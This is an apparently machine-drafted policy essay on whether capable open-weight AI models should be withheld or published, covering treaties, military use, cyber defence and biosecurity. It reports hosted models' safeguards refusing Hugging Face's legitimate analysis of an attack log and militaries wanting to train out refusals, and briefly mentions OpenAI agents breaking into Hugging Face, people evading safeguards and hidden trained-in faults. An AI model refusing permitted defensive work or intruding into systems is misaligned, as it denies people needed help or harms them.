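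Proposals to keep the most capable models out of circulation borrow from controls on weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track high-end chips much as they track fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons, by monitoring shipments, checking inventories and using chips that can report their location. Information security would protect model weights from theft, and safeguards would stop people from misusing the models they can access. Chip controls mostly hinder training models or running them at large scale. A terrorist cell with a stolen or published model could need only a few chips, so defence against small groups depends heavily on protecting the weights.

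The two halves of the plan fit together awkwardly. Barnett and Scher point out that security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage each other's projects. A developer would have to stop a well-funded criminal group without shutting out the best intelligence services.

Others want to shut out those services as well. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* is mainly a warning about models that companies use internally before release, or never release at all. If China stole one, it could use it to strengthen its military and distil cheaper models. The piece proposes that US intelligence agencies warn developers about attempted thefts and that the government help secure their systems. The argument concerns one rival state, and the measures would do little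 about a terrorist who downloads a published model.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless developers first solve problems they do not yet know how to solve. Their agenda lists about 400 research questions and is not yet a finished plan. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. One reason is the risk of misuse by terrorists. Another is that each additional group with a powerful model might build something uncontrollable, and would also have to agree to stop. They think a model that is useless for making weapons could still be too dangerous to publish if it speeds up AI research.

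Proponents would restrict weights, chips and training secrets. The secrets matter because better training methods reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, which weakens any control on chips. Barnett and Scher think governments may need to limit what researchers publish, and they list precedents to study, including classified information, the US Invention Secrecy Act and export controls on weapons technology. Such limits would go well beyond securing model files, affecting conferences, journals and possibly people's choice of employer.

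*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the same institute, sets more definite limits. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also ban some research and enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how that enforcement could work but leaves open which research to ban.

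### Where to draw the line

All these plans need a threshold, and choosing one is probably the hardest part. Barnett and Scher offer three examples of a model that should not spread: one that makes AI research five times more productive, one that reaches the "Critical" level in OpenAI's own risk framework, and one whose publication would make a global halt impossible. These thresholds could apply to quite different models. Developers can test for the first two, but the third depends on a forecast of how governments and companies would behave.

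The right threshold also depends on the malicious actor. Barnett and Scher note that help with biological weapons at the level of a doctoral scientist could transform what a terrorist group can do but make little difference to a state that already employs such scientists. For a rival state, help with AI research might matter more.

Training compute is easier to check than capability, but a fixed limit on it allows more capable models over time because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit of 10^24 operations because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They cite estimates that already exceed it for two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24). The limit would apply to new training, so it could not restrict those two models.

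Developers have often decided for themselves which models are safe to release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers fine-tuned the model for harmful tasks to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. They report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the fine-tuning helped most in biology, but that the altered model still performed worse on average than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models. They concluded that the release might add some new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

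The test was serious and went beyond what the law required, but OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the test and decided what counted as passing. The comparison with o3 measures only capability. OpenAI can watch o3's users and cut them off, which it can't do with an open model, so a somewhat weaker open model could still be more useful to a terrorist. The researchers expected that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" danger level.

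Models can also reach a threshold sooner than the people who set it expect. Most of the forecasters whom Williams and colleagues surveyed did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. The median expert had put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.5 percent if that happened, five times the baseline. If that risk is too high, developers should stop publishing open models when those models reach the same score. But a ban based on the score would withhold useful models for no benefit if the score turns out to be a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory.

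A government that sets the capability threshold for restricting models too low can raise it later, after some loss to research, competition and countries that rely on free models, but one that sets it too high cannot undo the releases it allowed. This is a good reason for caution near the threshold, though it doesn't help much in deciding where the threshold should be, since somebody could use it to oppose the release of almost any model.

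It is also unclear who should decide which models to withhold. Developers have a commercial interest in the decision, while a government may want to keep a capability for its own forces. Barnett and Scher leave the question open. Scher and colleagues would give the decision to a council that starts with only the United States and China and could later admit other powerful states. Other countries might reasonably object to those two deciding what everyone else may download.

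### When another country publishes

If American developers withhold a model and a Chinese or French company publishes one just as capable, a terrorist can download that one instead. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the US paused development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Estimates of this lag vary and it changes over time, but it limits what one country can achieve by withholding weights.

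A delay still has some benefit. In the invented example above, the model added 0.09 attacks a year, so keeping it out of circulation for six months would prevent 0.045 attacks on average, or about one for every 22 such delays. Defenders would also have six months to prepare. Whether these benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends on how bad an attack would be and whether defenders use the time.

Keeping the models out of circulation for longer would require governments to cooperate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists managing the risks of open-weight models as an area of mutual interest, because these models cross borders and no single developer can control them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also appeal to states' shared interests. This is a plausible basis for an agreement about terrorists, since a virus would harm both China and the United States.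 But the United States also wants to stay ahead of China, and Chinese officials may suspect that any limit on publishing models is meant to protect that lead. Chinese companies would also give up more than companies that already keep their models closed, because they have won users around the world by publishing theirs.

### The objection that the weapons debate is too narrow

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal think policymakers have been guarding against the wrong danger. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that the debate has focused on hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while armed forces already use AI to find and choose targets, work known in the military as intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). Its main examples are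 Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, AI systems that Israel has used in Gaza and that the paper links to a large civilian death toll.

The three acknowledge that those systems are not general-purpose commercial models, but they worry that commercial models could soon do similar work because developers train them on huge amounts of personal information. An adversary could use such a model to learn about the people in its training data, and then to watch or target them. The three therefore want developers to remove personal data from training sets, and governments to extend limits on selling such data to cover models trained on it. They also suggest that armed forces may need to keep their own AI separate from commercial models.

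Some call the argument over publishing weights futile because attackers can already extract training data, and even some parameters, from a hosted model by studying its answers. They also reject compute thresholds, since some smaller models perform as well as much larger ones.

People who want to withhold weights have a reasonable answer to part of this. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the paper by Nicholas Carlini and others that Khlaaf and colleagues rely on, shows how to steal only part of a model, which is far from a working copy. Distillation can reproduce many of a hosted model's abilities, but a lone attacker who could download a published model in an afternoon would struggle to do it. The two sides also have different actors in mind. States do most military targeting, and they have their own surveillance data and can often build or buy the models they need. The case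 for withholding weights is strongest against small groups that can neither build nor buy them.

The proposed remedy is incomplete, because even if developers removed every name and address from the training data, an intelligence service could give the finished model its own files on the people it was looking for.

But the objection does show a limit of the nonproliferation plans. A model well below the frontier can help match faces to names, so a threshold high enough to spare most open models would miss much of this use. When Khlaaf and colleagues wrote, the US reporting rules started at 10^26 FLOP. Almost no existing model reached that level, so the rules exempted the models that armed forces were already using. An insurgent group could probably use a model that nobody proposes to withhold to find informers in a village.

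## The case that open models strengthen defence

Supporters of open release think withholding weights would hurt defenders more than attackers. Some are retired generals, who want armed forces to have AI that works when the network is down and that no company can switch off. In July 2026 a group of technology companies made a broader case in an open letter. The main arguments are that armed forces can run, inspect and adapt an open-weight model without a vendor's permission, that having many suppliers is safer than having a few, that defenders need models as good as the attackers have, and that America's allies will build on Chinese models if they can't build on American ones. The US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has also endorsed open models.

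### A model the army can keep

In about 2024, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, studied the Pentagon's interest in open models. Its paper, *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, lists four likely benefits: more suppliers, cheaper maintenance, more secure operation, and military uses that commercial developers neglect. CSIS called its evidence preliminary and urged the Pentagon to collect data on where it uses open models and what they save.

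The simplest benefit is security. Many classified systems are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks. A hosted model can work there only if its developer agrees to install it, whereas anyone with the right clearance can carry in an open-weight model on a disk. Soldiers in the field can also lose access to a hosted model if an enemy jams their communications or destroys the data centre that runs it.

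In one test, a model small enough to run on a laptop did about as well on military questions as GPT-5, then one of the best hosted models. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) ran the test for the company EdgeRunner AI and reported it in *EdgeRunner 20B*. They took gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and trained it further on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites. They then compared it with GPT-5 on four sets of questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The small model did significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other seven.

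That is weaker than parity. One test had only 142 questions, too few to detect a moderate gap, and one of the two clear losses was on battlefield medicine. EdgeRunner also sells the model and keeps the tests secret for security reasons. But the result makes it plausible that a small model can answer doctrine questions about as well as a far larger one, and the US Army was interested enough to help build a successor. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reports that in August 2026 the two announced an Army version for air-gapped use.

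Armed forces also want to remove refusals, since a model trained to avoid discussing violence may refuse to answer an infantry officer's ordinary questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) introduced test sets of realistic military queries, chosen because models were likely to refuse them. Refusals may be rare on other questions. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military law, no model refused more than 1.7 percent of questions, and the two that refused most often were both open-weight. Switching to an open-weight model may therefore not reduce refusals by itself, but it lets an army train them out.

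None of this strictly requires publishing a model's weights. An army needs the weights on its own machines, but a developer could license it a private copy. In *A retired general's warning* (Dees, 2026), retired Major General Robert F. Dees complained that the Pentagon rents AI it does not control, and called for open models that the US government and its closest allies could audit and run. Some of the options he suggested, such as models the government develops itself, could stay secret.

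Supporters reply that private copies come with conditions. OpenAI has described an agreement with the Pentagon that limits domestic surveillance and places the company's cleared engineers alongside government users. CSIS thought closed developers were unlikely to let a rival contractor modify their weights. The United States has enough money and leverage to negotiate these terms, but a small ally may not, and a published model could be the only capable one it can keep.

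The claim about inspection is less convincing. Researchers with the weights can study a model's internal workings and attack it as an adversary would, which they can't fully do through an API. But Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that some questions, such as where a model's biases come from, also require the training data, which open-weight developers often keep private. A defence ministry can run a downloaded Chinese model without sending any data to China, but it would struggle to prove that nobody had trained a hidden fault into it.

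### One supplier or many

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic made dependence on a vendor a practical problem. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight other companies to put their AI on classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Michael said the department had deliberately signed up open-source providers as well as proprietary ones, and that the open-source effort was new. TechSpot reports that the agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia centres on its open Nemotron models.

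Retired Major General James "Spider" Marks, who once commanded the Army Intelligence Center, wrote in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* (2026) that no commander would accept a weapon or communications network with a single point of failure. The developer of a closed model can alter it, rewrite the rules for its use or restrict access overnight, while an army can maintain an open model whatever its developer decides.

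US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks, is preparing to switch between AI models from any source. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reported that its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said in April 2026 that the command had to build the infrastructure "just in case our operators want an open-source made-in-China model". Novotny was describing a contingency and took no position on whether developers should publish weights. Still, Novotny, who is responsible for offensive hacking, evidently thought a Chinese open model might one day be the best tool for some job.

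Using several hosted suppliers can also protect a customer against the loss of one, and most of the eight companies are known for closed models or cloud services. But switching is slow. Anthropic had lost its standing with the Pentagon by mid-April, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was still unfinished in September.

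CSIS argues that open weights could let contractors compete to maintain military AI. Models in military systems need retraining as conditions change, and if the weights are closed, only the developer can do that work and can charge accordingly. The US Army has paid heavily to be able to use other firms for hardware maintenance. When it chose a new assault aircraft, it rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because it did not meet requirements for open, modular design, including access to the technical data other firms would need for repairs.

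But many suppliers can depend on a few models. If twenty contractors all adapt the same open model, a flaw in that model may survive in every product. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, warns of such cascading failures. Kapoor and colleagues are more hopeful, because people customise open models heavily, which might make the resulting systems fail in different ways. Either could happen, so a defence ministry would need to know which base model each contractor uses before concluding that it had diversified.

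### The industry letter and its signatories

The open letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), extends the worry about single points of failure to the whole economy. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues that closed models can also be breached, misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It asks policymakers to fund computing power and shared training resources and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

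Many of the signatories stand to gain from open models, as 吕 (2026) explains in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an analysis for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and plans to spend $26 billion developing them over five years. Meta can use free models to undercut rivals' subscriptions. Venture capital firms back start-ups that could not afford to train a large model themselves. EdgeRunner, which sells the military model described above, signed later.

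The companies that did not sign the letter at launch also had financial interests, so the arguments have to be judged on their merits. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories. According to Yicai's analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing stock market listings that depended on the value of their closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI. Google has since signed, but Anthropic has not. The two late signatures are mildly informative because both companies sell access to closed models, but both also publish smaller open models, and the letter commits them to nothing.

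### When safeguards stop the defenders

The letter's main security argument is that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with comparable abilities. An example came the week before, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff had to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first gave the log to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands.

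The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on the company's own servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did in hours what would usually take days, and that none of the passwords and keys in the log left its systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and argues that safeguards on closed models can create security problems of their own. A specialist quoted by SC Media had the same problem, and was still using an older Claude model because newer ones increasingly refused to analyse attack code.

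An attacker can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. Supporters of open models answer that attackers can already get around safeguards, so strict ones mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules. This is only partly right, because getting around a hosted model's safeguards takes effort and risks a ban, and someone running an open model at home faces neither.

Developers could instead give vetted defenders a hosted model with looser safeguards. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Axios reports that by April OpenAI was already offering governments a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Vetted access would have solved the problem of refusals if Hugging Face had obtained it before the attack, but the company would still have had to send the stolen credentials to another company.

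Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has its own servers and employs AI engineers. The largest open-weight models require computing power and expertise to run, which limits their defensive use as well as their misuse. A rural water company could download GLM-5.2 for free but have nowhere to run it, so it would depend on a security firm that could run it.

### Marginal risk

Judging whether a release does more harm than good requires knowing what attackers could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues, 25 researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, some of which publish open models, proposed a six-step method for assessing this. They define marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that an open model adds beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. They applied the method to software that automatically searches for security flaws.

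| Step | What the analyst does | Findings for automated flaw-finding in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Name the misuse, the actors and their resources | Individual hackers, small groups or state-sponsored attackers use AI to find flaws |
| 2. Existing risk | Describe the danger without open models | Attackers already had automated tools, and need only one flaw while defenders must cover them all |
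| 3. Existing defences | Describe the protection already in place | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders running the same tools first |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Compare the open model with the alternatives | No known case of malicious users succeeding this way; closed providers would also struggle to tell attackers from legitimate testers |
| 5. Ease of defence | Ask how defenders could adapt | AI can improve testing tools and explain malware, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
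| 6. Uncertainty | State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models don't upset the balance |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same method, however, they found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made such images much easier to produce and they seemed hard to defend against. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete, though this does not mean that those studies were wrong about the danger.

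The low rating for flaw-finding should stand only as long as its assumptions hold. By 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had identified thousands of possible flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so better models may well have changed the balance. The Hugging Face case points in the opposite direction, since the closed models' safeguards left a defender with worse tools than it needed. Anyone using the framework today would have to redo steps four to six.

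A deeper problem is that risk can accumulate when developers compare each new model with existing open ones. In deciding whether to release gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* explains that OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little after publishing the weights. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next developer. Suppose each of ten successive releases raises the expected number of attacks by 10 percent, which every developer considers tolerable. Together, the releases multiply that number by about 2.6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that small increases can add up to a substantial one.

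Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method also can't anticipate dangers nobody has thought of, and that it offers no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of a release. An army's gain from owning a model would not appear in the table.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Attackers and defenders have different work to do with the same model. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, break the defender's job into stages. Someone must generate reports of possible flaws, check them, prepare repairs, and have the software's maintainers review and ship the result. The cost of each accepted repair is

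(*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) ÷ (*N* × *p*),

where *G*, *V*, *R* and *T* are the total costs of those four stages, *N* is the number of reports and *p* is the share that describe real flaws.

In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 reports for $10,000, and 200 of them are real. Checking each report takes an hour. For each real one, preparing a repair takes ten hours and reviewing it takes five. If all this labour costs $100 an hour, the total is $410,000, or $2,050 per repair. If the model were free, the cost per repair would fall only to $2,000. A free open-weight model would barely help this defender unless it also saved labour in the later stages. Pesoli and colleagues think AI can do some of that work, such as drafting repairs, but they expect review and release to become the bottleneck, especially for open-source projects with few maintainers.

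Attackers do not have to repair the flaws they find, but turning a flaw into a dependable attack still takes much more work. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a working, previously unknown way into an iPhone, and Pesoli and colleagues argue that cheap AI reports of flaws do not bring such prices down to the cost of running a model. Many attackers do not need a new flaw. In Verizon's 2025 figures, which Pesoli and colleagues cite, 20 percent of breaches began with a software flaw, 22 percent with misused login details and 16 percent with phishing.

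The most impressive defensive result so far came from a closed model. Mozilla reported that Mythos had identified 271 bugs for a single version of its Firefox browser, 180 of them rated high in severity. Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected organisations, so Mozilla could fix the bugs before most attackers had a comparable tool. Releasing the model openly at the same time would have removed that head start. But restricting a model means somebody has to choose who gets early access. In April, according to Axios, the National Security Agency had Mythos while CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian infrastructure, did not.

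Early polling cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* suggests a growing consensus that the balance may favour attackers in the short term, and most of the cybersecurity specialists in IST's survey agreed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones. The effect probably differs between defenders. A company that can check and release fixes within days may gain from an open model, while a hospital running ten-year-old equipment gets little benefit and faces more capable attackers.

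### American or Chinese models

Marks, Brookings and the letter all argue that American restrictions would leave other countries to supply open models. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping presented China as a champion of open-source AI. Allies that want a model of their own will take the best available, and if that is Chinese, they will build their tools and skills around it. The Hugging Face case showed that reliance on Chinese models extended to the United States itself. Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American company used a Chinese model to analyse an attack by American models.

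Allies could use hosted American models instead of open ones, but they would then depend on the US government as well as the vendor. SC Media reports that in 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to both Mythos and Fable. This could have disrupted the systems of any foreign defence ministry that relied on either model.

China's armed forces can download American weights too, and how much this matters depends on how good the American model is. If it only matches what Chinese companies already publish, it gives China and everyone else little new ability, and allies gain an alternative supplier. If it is far better, it will win over more allies but will also give rivals and criminals the most new ability. The case for competing with China is therefore strongest when American companies publish models about as good as the Chinese ones and keep anything much stronger to themselves.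 Brookings wants American open models to be "on par with or better than" the best from China, but the risk begins when they are better. Even matching has a drawback if Chinese developers respond by publishing something stronger, because the next American release would then have to be stronger too.

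## The case for testing before release and preparing for spread

Some people take a position between withholding the most capable models and publishing them freely. They think governments and companies can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but cannot prevent it. They want powerful models tested before release, and want defenders to use the delay to protect what attackers might target. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this view. It argued that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more companies build advanced AI, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

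### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, set out the best-known version of this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), a response to the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. She accepts most of their premises about the danger but rejects the conclusion that only strict and lasting limits on access can manage it.

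Toner distinguishes the frontier from a fixed level of capability. Training the best model in the world costs more every year, so few companies can do it and governments can monitor them. But someone who wants to hack a power grid needs only a model that is good enough for the task, and once one developer has trained such a model, the cost of matching it falls quickly. If the first model costs $100 million to train and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, another developer could match it for about $11 million after two years and about $410,000 after five.

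Toner illustrates what this does to a control regime by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a similar comparison with nuclear nonproliferation, which took a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because bombs depend on a scarce physical material.

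As costs fall, terrorists are more likely to get a model that a company has published than to train one themselves. A cell with $410,000 would still need engineers who can train a model, and few cells have them. But dozens of companies could become able to build the model, and only one would have to publish it. Toner's argument is therefore strongest where many developers are willing to publish, and weaker where a few governments could persuade every developer not to.

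Toner also limits her argument to misuse. Controls on advanced chips might still help governments track who can build frontier models. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI that escapes human control. Barnett and Scher, who fear that loss of control, could accept everything she writes about terrorists and still want a halt. Toner suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which isn't far from her own position.

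### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. To lengthen it, she suggests that companies keep their newest models private for a while, as most leading American developers already do. She also suggests that researchers get better at predicting capabilities, so that preparation can begin before any model has them.

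Whether the buffer is long enough depends on the target. If *H* is the time needed to protect it, *L* the lag before attackers get the capability, and *F* the warning that a forecast gives beforehand, then the target stays exposed for

*H* − (*L* + *F*),

or not at all if the result is zero or less. Take a lag of six months and a forecast six months ahead of the first model. Defenders who start at once can finish a two-month software repair with ten months to spare, but a three-year vaccine programme leaves people exposed for two years. Delaying publication by another six months would cut that to eighteen months.

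Forecasts of AI progress have been good in some areas. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a prediction from early 2025 that the top score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent in early 2026. When that time came, leading models scored around 80 percent and Mythos scored 93 percent. Forecasts in biology have been worse. AI matched expert virologists on the troubleshooting test years earlier than most of Williams and colleagues' forecasters expected. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

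### Patching software

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the closest so far to a trial of the idea. In April 2026 the company gave Mythos to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. By late May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

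Repairing the bugs was much harder than finding them. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*, reported that in April alone Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint, and that it was finding bugs faster than the company's engineers could patch them. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, had even less capacity to make repairs, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

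Anthropic has been reporting flaws to open-source projects faster than the projects have been patching them. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures relayed in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Over those five months, the projects received about 3,500 new reports and patched about 530 flaws. At that rate of patching, clearing the existing backlog would take nearly four years even with no new reports.

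VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the gap to different ways of counting: 217 is the number of flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 figure covers every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products, so the public record mainly covers the projects with the fewest staff.

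Companies repairing their own code have moved faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, they used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, even though it ran on a weaker model than Mythos. Paid engineers and control over the code seem to have mattered more than access to the best model.

AI can write patches too, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to repair six serious and complex flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing how the software worked. They often closed some attack routes and left others open. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine bugs, but they suggest that skilled engineers will still have to check important repairs.

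A patch protects only the people who install it. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that the median time organisations take to fully resolve flaws that attackers are known to exploit has risen from 32 to 43 days. The average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation is now under one day.

Software companies and maintainers write the patches, and the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids test and install them. Aspen Digital wants CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, to give operators suitable models, training and help in checking the results, because a list of possible flaws is of little use to a utility that can't tell which are real. Developers have begun to pay for some of this work. Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants from seven technology companies to help maintainers sort reports and fix flaws. In August, Anthropic added $35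 million in credits for open-source security, TNW (2026) reported, though the credits presumably pay for the use of a model and not for volunteers' time.

AI companies also decide which defenders get a model early. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged its programmes for defenders into three tiers of access in October 2026. Adding defenders spreads the benefit beyond the largest firms but also gives an intruder more accounts to steal.

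### Screening DNA orders and planning for emergencies

For biology, Toner suggests screening access to key materials and services, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She offers these as a sketch, not expert recommendations.

Screening DNA orders can stop someone from using a model's advice to make a physical weapon. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checks who the customer is. Governments would probably have to make this compulsory, since an attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening also works against users of open models, but not against someone who gets the DNA another way or orders a sequence that the software doesn't recognise. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) suggests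 training defensive AI to spot malicious DNA designs, along with phishing and card fraud. *Beyond the Binary* recommends that biosecurity and non-proliferation agencies also tighten their oversight of laboratory equipment, precursor materials and sensitive databases.

These preparations take longer than patching. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) think that a few weeks with Mythos might have been enough for companies such as Mozilla to patch their software, whereas vaccines and stockpiles need long lead times. Health ministries would therefore have to spend money based on a forecast, possibly years before a model justified it.

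Some attacks would succeed anyway, so governments also need emergency plans. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked through three scenarios for the United States in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. In one, people get around the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons. They recommend an AI preparedness unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. They also recommend a hotline with staff who can recognise an AI emergency. Officials would hold regular drills and agree in advance which events trigger a response and which agency is responsible for what.

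*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, also proposes policy "playbooks" that would set out the government's powers to respond to various AI risks and how warnings would reach key decision makers. A group led by the White House science office and the National Security Council would write them. The playbooks are meant to speed up the government's response, since an ordinary US regulation can take two to three years. But plans become outdated, and the national plan for cyber incidents went eight years without a substantive revision. The government cannot retrieve a model's weights once they are published, so a playbook for misuse of an open model would have to focus on limiting the damage, for instance by disconnecting vulnerable systems or distributing protective equipment.

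Leicht and Phillips-Robins also give a political reason to prepare. If a frightening open model appears and civilian officials have no accepted way to judge it, security agencies can easily persuade leaders that a ban is the only choice. People who want open models to survive therefore have some interest in building the tests.

### Making release depend on tests

*Beyond the Binary*, written by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations in July 2025, proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could remain open, and the paper describes more limited kinds of access for those above a danger threshold.

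| Release | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone | Almost nothing |
| Verified access | Researchers with checked credentials, who download the weights | Who gets a copy, and the security rules they must follow |
| Sandbox | Researchers who work with the model in a closed environment, without its weights | The weights and the environment |
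| No release | Nobody outside the developer | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |

Verified access is modelled on the practice of medical databases such as UK Biobank. Unlike with sandboxes, a single researcher can make the restricted weights public by leaking the file. Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, when access was limited to approved applicants.

*Beyond the Binary* leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and infrastructure. It illustrates the need for common standards with two models from May 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published an update to R1 that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so without a shared test, outsiders had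 no good way to tell whether R1 was as dangerous.

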